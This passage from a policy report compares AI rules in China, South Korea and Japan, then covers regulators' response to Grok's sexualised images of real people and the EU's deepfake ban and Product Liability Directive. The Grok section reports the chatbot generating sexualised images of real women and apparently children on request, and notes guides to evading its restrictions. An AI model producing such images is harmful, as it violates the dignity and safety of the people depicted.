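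These statements are good evidence that senior officials take severe risks seriously, but weaker evidence that the rules address those risks. China still has no binding test for dangerous capabilities, and the CAC is not known to have refused a model because of them. A law requiring companies to report incidents during development would be a real change, since the Interim Measures cover a model only once its developer offers it to the public. China could introduce dangerous-capability tests quickly because developers already have to submit an assessment before launch.

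Supporters of approval before release can point out that it has not ruined the Chinese industry. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the best closed American models, despite China's shortage of chips. But testing models for dangerous capabilities would take more expertise than testing their political answers, and might delay the strongest models for longer.

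### Developers that do not serve China

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the Interim Measures give the CAC almost no influence over how they train or test them. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users without complying, the CAC can have it blocked, but a company that was not trying to sell there loses little. The amended Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreign organisations that seriously harm China's cybersecurity. It might apply if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, though the company would need assets in China.

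A foreign company that does want Chinese customers has to adapt, as Apple's experience shows. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 but received regulatory approval in China only in July 2026, and was reportedly going to work with Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In October the authorities cleared Alibaba's models for use in Apple Intelligence, but by the middle of that month Apple had still not launched the service in mainland China (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Apple itself confirmed the approval (China Daily, 2026, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*). Apple could meet the Chinese rules by using local models in China, without changing the models it uses elsewhere.

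Chinese rules probably have more influence abroad through open-weight models. ifeng cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models made up 17.1% of downloads worldwide over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8%. Developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series alone. Publishing weights may not need approval, because the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface. But Chinese companies often use the same models in their chatbots at home, so the published weights can reflect data filtering and training that they did to satisfy the CAC.

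A foreign developer that builds on such a model may therefore adopt some of its political restrictions without dealing with a Chinese official. The developer can remove many of these restrictions with further training. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

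## A law based on computing power: South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the AI models trained with the most computation to assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the government. Unlike China, South Korea does not approve models before their release. The Act also applies to foreign companies, but its fines are very small, and the government has postponed them until at least January 2027.

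### What the Act covers

Much of the Act is industrial policy. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English list of its articles (2026) has 17 on developing AI technology and industry and ten on ethics and trustworthiness. Of those ten, only Article 32 deals with the safety of the most powerful models.

Most of the other duties depend on how a company uses AI. Providers of generative AI must tell users about it and label what it produces. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact AI". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act's opening articles, defines this as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in areas such as medical devices, hiring and loans. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can fall under both the high-impact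 rules and Article 32.

Under Article 4, the Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This reach is broader than that of the EU's AI Act, whose rules for models depend on supply in the EU. However, the Korean Act's duties fall on "AI business operators". According to *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a developer counts as one only if it provides its AI to others. An American company that keeps a model for its own staff could argue that the Act does not apply to it. The Act also defines users as people who receive an AI product or service, so if an escaped model attacked a Korean company's network, that company would not obviously count as a user.

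### The threshold and the safety duties

The Act's safety duties apply above a threshold of training computation, which the Act left to an enforcement decree. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure and the same as in California's SB 53. This is the total number of operations used in training, though some English summaries wrongly describe it as operations per second.

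The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, lists two conditions that a system must meet besides crossing the threshold: it must use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Both conditions are vague, and a developer above the threshold could use them to argue that it is exempt. In the EU, by contrast, crossing its own threshold is enough for a model to be presumed to pose systemic risk.

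If a system meets all the conditions, the company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle and set up a process for managing them. It sends the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT but does not have to wait for approval. A draft of the ministry's detailed rules set reporting deadlines of seven days to three months and required yearly reports, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

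Officials called these duties a world first and expected them to cover only "a very limited set" of models (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The claim to be first is doubtful because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. The ministry does not appear to have published a list of the covered models or their exact number.

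The number has probably grown since January. At the chip speed used earlier for the EU threshold (4 × 10^14 useful operations per second), 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. A data centre the size of Colossus 2, with the equivalent of over a million such chips, could do so in about three days.

### Working out a model's computation

A developer can estimate the computation for pre-training before it begins, using a simple formula:

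training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

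6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations

This is more than four times the EU threshold but less than half the Korean one. The company would have to notify the European Commission but would have no duties under Article 32 of the Korean act. To reach the Korean threshold with the same number of parameters, it would have to train the model on about 33 trillion tokens.

The model's design can matter as much as its size. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those.

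| Hypothetical model | Training tokens | Computation | EU line (10^25) | Korean line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion parameters, all used for each token | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 500 billion parameters, 50 billion used for each token | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, all used for each token | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

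A company can also calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Baker Botts reports that the draft Korean rules accepted several methods, including theoretical estimates. This is convenient for developers, but the ministry would struggle to check an estimate without records from the data centres, most of which are abroad.

### What the figure misses

The formula covers pre-training and leaves out post-training unless the developer adds it. Post-training used to take a small share of the total computation, but developers now have models attempt huge numbers of problems at this stage. If the company in the example used another 6 × 10^25 operations for post-training, its total would rise to 1.05 × 10^26, just over the Korean threshold. The decree refers to cumulative training computation, so these operations should count. It is less clear how to count the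 attempts the model makes during this training, many of which the developer discards.

Later training can also improve a model far out of proportion to the computation it uses. DeepSeek reported that fully training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time (cited in Prabhakar et al.). At the chip speed assumed above, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used post-training to turn V3 into R1, which was strong at reasoning.

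Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses when it answers. The example model needs roughly 10^12 operations for every token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^15. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. A company can also run many copies at once and have them check each other's work. The same model can therefore be much more dangerous when its user has a large computing budget, even though its training computation is the same.

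A fixed threshold also works less well over time. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more models exceed it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. The Korean law's requirement of state-of-the-art technology can exclude outdated models, but it cannot bring in a small model with dangerous abilities.

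On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party introduced a bill that could fill that gap. The bill would let the state designate and supervise models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). It was one of nine bills to amend the Act that members of parliament introduced within about six weeks.

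### Local representatives

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea may have to appoint a local representative, who can be a person or a company. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that this duty applies if the company meets any one of four tests:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million);
- its revenue from AI services in that year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million);
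- it had an average of at least a million users a day in Korea over the last three months of that year;
- it has been fined for disobeying an order under the Act.

The representative submits the company's safety results under Article 32, asks the ministry whether a product counts as high-impact AI, and helps the company meet the duties for such products, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the Act treats the violation as the company's. The company must report the representative's contact details to the ministry and publish them online.

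A local representative gives Korean officials someone in the country to contact, even when the developer has no staff or servers there. But the representative may not hold any of the company's money or know much about how the company trained a model in California.

Compliance was poor at first. In August 2026, ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* reported that Anthropic was the only foreign company to have notified the ministry of a representative. The ministry planned to find out why others were late, press them to comply and meet foreign AI companies before the end of the year. It already had working contacts with these companies, so it could reach them even without the notices. Son reported in DigitalToday, for example, that OpenAI had appointed a representative under Korea's privacy law. That law only requires a company to name the representative in its privacy policy.

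### Fines and the grace period

If the ministry suspects that a company's risk assessment violates the law, it first investigates and can order the company to stop or correct the violation. The ministry can fine the company only if it disobeys the order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The same maximum applies to companies that fail to tell users about generative or high-impact AI, or fail to appoint a representative.

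The decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a representative at 20 million won, whether it is the first violation or the third. 이 warns companies not to expect a lighter fine for a first offence. Still, for a company with 1 trillion won in revenue, the fine is 0.002% of a year's sales, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

An order to suspend a service would hurt a large developer much more than any of these fines, because Korea has many paying users and a public order from one government might attract other governments' attention.

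None of this is likely to happen during the grace period, which lasts at least a year from January 2026. Until it ends, the ministry will generally investigate or fine companies only in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry is not known to have investigated or fined any developer under the Act in 2026.

It has spent the year mostly on guidance, including guidelines on the safety of advanced AI and a help desk for companies. By September, the help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labels, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Labels probably cause more confusion than the compute threshold because few companies are close to the threshold.

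### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage research and the use of AI. The Act asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no compute threshold, detailed safety duties or penalties. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people, ask companies for information, advise them and publish its findings.

Publicity can influence a company that wants Japanese customers or government contracts. A bank, for example, is unlikely to buy a chatbot that the government has just criticised. Publicity probably works less well on a developer that has few customers in Japan or whose users do not care. Japan's officials also cannot penalise a company that ignores their questions, whereas the European Commission relied on its power to do so when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests.

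The two countries' approaches are more alike in practice than in law. A $20,000 fine deters a company with billions in revenue little more than no fine would, and Korea is not yet collecting fines. The main difference is that Korea can require a safety report and order a company to suspend a service.

### The arguments for each approach

Defenders of Japan's approach argue that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, and that officials can revise guidance in weeks while a law takes years. They add that existing laws on crime, privacy and copyright already punish many harmful uses. Japan also wants to attract developers and catch up in its use of AI, and fears that new penalties would deter companies. These arguments are good for ordinary products but weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power station, because punishing the attacker afterwards does not make the developer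 test the model first.

Korean ministers also want faster development, but with some binding rules. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote in September that Korea should speed up research and industrial use while keeping working brakes, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. Bae argued that a leading country has room to slow down, but that slowing down would be quite different for a country still catching up. The high threshold fits this view because it exempts smaller developers from the safety duties.

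Amazon's cloud business has praised Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the first year (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Amazon sells AI services in Korea, so it benefits from light enforcement. Korean civil society groups criticized the draft decree, calling the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*.

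The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate the figure before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and a small company can see at once that it is exempt. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that the threshold is crude and that computation does not reliably predict risk. ITIF would rather have the government test how models perform once they are in use.

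Such tests would measure danger more directly, but they come late for a model that can do serious harm on its first day, and someone still has to decide which models to test. A threshold is more useful for choosing those models than for measuring danger. The EU uses its own threshold in roughly this way, and can add or remove models afterwards.

Korea's rules for AI agents are less settled. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the Act for not making clear which company has which duties, and for offering too little help to people harmed when an AI system acts by itself (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). In December 2026, ETNews reported that a study group set up by the ministry had since drafted a plan to clarify the Act's terms, but keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum and leave agents under existing law. The ministry can start enforcing the current safety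 duties when the grace period ends, without a new law, whereas Japan's parliament would have to amend the AI Promotion Act before officials could fine anyone under it.

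## Harmful output: the response to Grok's sexualised images

South Korea has barely begun to enforce the duties it places on developers, but in January 2026 authorities in many countries acted within days against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok was altering photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses, and posting the results on X, the social network owned by the same group. The authorities used laws on online platforms, telecommunications, privacy and crime. X restricted the tool within two weeks, but by early December neither the British regulator Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided whether X had broken the law.

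### What Grok produced

People can use Grok through its own website and app or through its account on X. In late December 2025, X let users have Grok edit any picture on the platform. Someone could ask Grok to edit a woman's photograph to show her in a bikini, and the altered picture would appear publicly under her post. Grok could make such images from ordinary photos, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, and the victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors.

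The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December onwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. It also examined about 20,000 of Grok's images and found that just over half showed people in very little clothing, most of them women.

The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X in eleven days, and classified about 65% as sexualised, which implies some three million in total. In the sample, 101 sexualised images appeared to show children:

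101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The estimate of 23,000 has a sampling error of about a fifth either way because the sample contained so few of these images. The total could be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. The law professor Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the central estimate as a minimum when she writes that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, which are not always illegal, and it did not check how many images came from photographs of real people who had not consented. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both counts leave out pictures that users made privately in Grok's own app.

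### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Authorities | X |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | India and Malaysia send X notices | X warns users against making illegal content |
| 5 January | Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
| 9 January | | X lets only paying subscribers request images from Grok in public posts |
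| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block on conditions | |
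| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation, and French authorities search X's offices | |
| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission opens an inquiry | |

### The laws behind the responses

| Authority | Law | Connecting factor | Maximum penalty | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Users in Britain | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; blocking by court order | Investigation still open |
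| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Users in the EU | 6% of worldwide turnover | Proceedings still open |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | 2020 regulation on online services | Users in Indonesia | Blocking | Block lasted about three weeks |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Users in Malaysia | Blocking and prosecution | Block lasted 12 days |
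| Paris prosecutors | French Criminal Code | Publication in France and X's French offices | For an individual, three years in prison and €75,000 | Search of X's offices and summons to Musk |
| British privacy regulator | UK GDPR | Data of people in Britain | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Investigation began in February |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | X's European headquarters in Dublin | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Inquiry began in February |

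Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage of revenue or turnover, the higher figure applies.

The Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. The platform must also update its assessment before making a significant change to the service, as Heywood and Znaty of the law firm Taylor Wessing point out. This duty is the closest the Act comes to regulating development. It means X should have considered what people might do with Grok's image editing before adding it.

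Ofcom used its formal powers to demand information from X's Irish company, and in October narrowed the case to illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom will issue a provisional decision if it has reasonable grounds to believe the company broke the law. X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. In the most serious cases of continuing violations, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with it.

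The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced these risks for Grok. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the 6% ceiling on fines in connection with a case against TikTok.

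Indonesia and Malaysia had internet providers cut off access to Grok first and negotiated afterwards, much as Italy had done with ChatGPT in 2023. To do this, they did not need to establish what X had done wrong inside the company. Such a block is quick, but people can get around it with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

French prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged manipulation of its algorithm when they added the sexual images to the case. Since 2024, French law has made it a crime to publish a sexually explicit AI-generated picture of a person without their consent. Prosecutors summoned Musk and a former close associate for voluntary interviews in April. The fines are small for a company of this size, but a criminal inquiry can target individual managers. X's French offices also gave investigators a place to search.

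The British privacy investigation covers X and xAI, and both the development and deployment of Grok. Ireland leads the corresponding EU inquiry under the GDPR's lead-authority rule. Privacy law applies because Grok processed photographs of identifiable people, so that law would be less useful against images of an entirely fictional child.

### Which pressure made X change Grok

X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that X introduced its first restriction on 9 January, the deadline Ofcom had set. Indonesia and Malaysia had not yet blocked Grok, so their blocks cannot explain this change, although fear of being blocked might. The restriction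 was weak because subscribers could still make the images.

X made the more important change on 14 January, after both blocks and the start of Ofcom's investigation, and on the same day that California began its own. American senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Because so many authorities acted in the same week, the dates cannot show which of them persuaded X, or whether bad publicity alone would have been enough.

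X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where this was illegal, and IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports the announcement in similar terms. Tying the restriction to local law suggests that X's lawyers were looking at what each country prohibited. It also gives governments a reason to ban creating such images as well as publishing them. British ministers had promised two days earlier to bring an offence of this kind into force.

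Malaysia and Indonesia restored access after X promised further safeguards. X had already made its main changes by then, so the blocks may have gained little beyond local assurances. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined X over Grok when it made those changes. The prospect of a penalty may have helped prompt them, especially as the Commission had fined X in another DSA case only a month earlier.

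Ofcom's pressure had a more visible effect on a side issue. During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes open pornography that X had restricted to adults. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. But the fault had little to do with Grok, and fixing it probably cost X much less than limiting a popular feature.

Despite the January restrictions, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

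### Why a stand-alone chatbot escapes platform law

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. In a statement on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

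Suppose a man uses Grok's own app to edit a photograph of a female colleague so that she appears undressed, and keeps the result on his phone. Because no other user sees the picture and Grok has not searched the web, the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply to xAI. If he later posts the picture on X, X must deal with it. If he instead asks Grok for the picture in a public post on X, the Act covers it as soon as Grok replies. The harm to her begins when he makes the picture, but the regulator's power over the company depends on which version of Grok he uses.

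If the picture is pornographic, the Act may require xAI to check users' ages. Those checks would protect children from seeing the picture but would not help the woman in it. Ofcom was considering investigating xAI over age checks, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by stand-alone Grok.

The DSA has a similar limit. It covers AI tools inside a platform or search engine but not separate apps that undress people in photographs, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

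Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual risk reports, and that it classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk in one of them. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because the legal and technical links between the services make Grok either part of X or a related system. This reading makes sense, since X let Grok post pictures directly to its users. If the Commission adopts it, Meta and Google will also find it harder to leave AI models out of the risk assessments for their large platforms.

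Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. If X had included Grok in a risk assessment, it would have had to explain how so few people could manage the chatbot's risks. X might still have launched the feature, because the DSA leaves the first judgment to the company.

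### New laws in Britain

Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, including when AI had made it. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create such an image or ask someone else to create it. This gives victims some of the protection they lacked, because they can now go to the police even if the offender never shares the image. The new offence does not by itself require xAI to change its model.

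On 16 February the government announced amendments that would extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots it did not cover. Three days later it proposed requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. Under the proposal, a victim would have to report an image only once for several platforms to remove it and delete later copies. The 48-hour rule had become law by October, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on deepfakes of European politicians. In September, Ofcom (2026) had warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

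The government also planned to ban the creation and supply of AI tools "specifically designed" to make fake nude images. In *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, Burton asked whether this would cover a system with many uses, such as Grok. The ordinary meaning of "specifically designed" would exclude Grok, because xAI designed it for many purposes. Such a ban is useful against small specialist apps, but it would not have prevented what happened on X.

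### The AI Act's ban

The EU's ban deals with this problem directly. Parliament and the member states added it to the Commission's proposal for amending the AI Act during negotiations in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that they had seen the amendments as a chance to fill a perceived gap in the law.

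Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate two kinds of material. One is realistic pictures, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other is child sexual abuse material. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market if either of these conditions applies:

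- the provider intends the system to generate such material;
- the system's design or training makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and correct misuse.

The second condition can apply to a general chatbot. If users can repeatedly undress strangers in images with ordinary requests, the developer cannot defend itself by saying it built the system for something else. But a single success by an expert who has rewritten the software would not meet the condition.

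The ban affects development more than an order to remove pictures does. The possible safeguards listed in the regulation's recitals include cleaning the training data, teaching a model to refuse, filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. As with the Munich order on song lyrics, a filter for local users would probably be enough for a closed model but not for an open-weight one. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to act during training. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

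The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Office is responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those inside very large platforms. Grok belongs to both groups, so the AI Office can act on the stand-alone version as well as the one inside X. For the version inside X, it should start from the platform's risk assessment under the DSA, which will be of little use if X continues to leave Grok out of it.

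However, the ban would probably miss many of the pictures that caused the scandal. It covers exposed intimate parts and sexual activity, and the recitals expressly exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini is therefore usually outside the ban, even if it humiliates her and she never agreed to it. X's January restriction was broader on this point. Privacy law can still apply to such a picture, and so can the DSA if the picture is illegal under national law or contributes to a systemic risk on a large platform.

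### Free speech and over-filtering

Musk has said that Grok's critics want an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. This is a poor defence of the images themselves. A woman who objects to a fake nude of herself does not stop anyone from criticising her, and most of the countries concerned restrict sexual images of children in any medium.

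The free speech argument is much stronger against blocking all of X. A block would deprive millions of people of news, political debate and private messages in order to stop one feature. Ofcom says the law sets a high bar for blocks and that it is unlikely to seek them routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression. A court can order a block only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm in Britain. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok rather than all of X, which was more proportionate but still cut off people who used the chatbot for work or study.

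EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other rights groups, makes a more detailed case against the AI Act's ban. The groups fear that vague concepts of intimacy will lead companies to filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting consensual adult expression and information about sexual and reproductive health. They also worry about security researchers and about liability for a general-purpose system just because someone managed to misuse it. In their view, legislators rushed the ban through in a simplification package instead of using the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibited practices.

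The final text answers some of these objections. It allows images made with consent, medical uses and unrealistic drawings, and requires only reasonable safeguards from systems with other purposes. It also allows testers to check whether a system complies with the rules on child sexual abuse material, if national law permits it. There is no equally explicit exception for testing whether a system produces sexual images of adults, but testers can use photographs of people who consent. Over-filtering remains a risk, since a developer facing a fine of 7% of turnover may find it easier to refuse every request involving a naked body. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It could use them to explain when such caution is unnecessary.

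### Enforcement against large platforms and small apps

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another prohibition when it had not finished enforcing the DSA. She argues that if the Commission cannot act effectively against images of child sexual abuse, it will struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design. She also notes intense pressure from the American government to reduce enforcement. Her argument is persuasive for the version of Grok inside X, but the new ban is still worth having because stronger enforcement of the DSA would not extend it to a stand-alone app.

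Small companies with no reputation or European business to protect may be harder to regulate. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight were in fake sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing tool. The policy brief concludes that the strongest EU duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad.

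It recommends making app stores, payment providers and website hosts check whom they serve. When the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). An app store can remove an app whose developer a regulator cannot easily fine, though the developer may still offer it through a website.

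## Compensation: the EU's new Product Liability Directive

If regulators fine X over Grok, the people in the pictures will get none of the money. People who want compensation for harm from an AI product usually have to sue. Suing in the EU will become easier for some injured people from 9 December 2026, when *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, begins to apply. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so they must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The rules also cover American developers that sell in the EU.

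### Software as a product

Lawyers disputed whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly does. According to its recitals, software is covered whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A free chatbot is also a product if a company offers it as part of its business.

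The Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products released on that day outside both the old and the new rules. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification comes from a software update or an AI system's own learning. Because developers replace their models often, most leading AI products will probably come under the new rules fairly soon.

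Information is not a product under the directive, so it is unclear whether the directive covers harmful advice from a chatbot. An Austrian newspaper once told its readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the harm came only from the information. The chatbot is probably better seen as software that behaved dangerously, but the directive's recitals do not settle the point. Hacker's proposal of strict liability for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), modelled on the law for medicines, would remove the doubt.

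### Defects, learning and security updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at its design, its instructions and how people can be expected to use it, including some kinds of misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer will not escape liability just by telling users that its chatbot makes mistakes. The release of a safer model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

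Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after its release. If a company designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. This matters for AI because developers often cannot predict what their models will do.

Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after they release a product. But a software manufacturer can be liable for such defects while it controls the product, which includes being able to update it. A company can therefore be liable for failing to supply a security update, but not if it supplied one and the owner did not install it. The developer of a closed model keeps control for as long as it offers the model. If a hacker exploits a security hole that made the product defective, the manufacturer must still compensate the victim in full.

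### Damage and evidence

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It removes the old €500 deductible for property damage. National law determines whether victims also receive compensation for pain and suffering.

A privacy violation, discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough for a claim under the Directive. A woman in one of Grok's fake images could claim only if she suffered covered damage, such as a medically recognised illness, and showed that a defect in Grok had caused it.

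Getty abandoned its claim about AI training partly for lack of evidence, but under the Directive a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company being sued to disclose relevant evidence. This could include test results and reports of earlier incidents, and the court can require the company to present it clearly. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets.

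If a company does not comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This rule could be especially useful against American developers, because a German court can rule against a company that keeps its evidence in California.

The court also presumes:

- a defect, if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage;
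- causation, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect;
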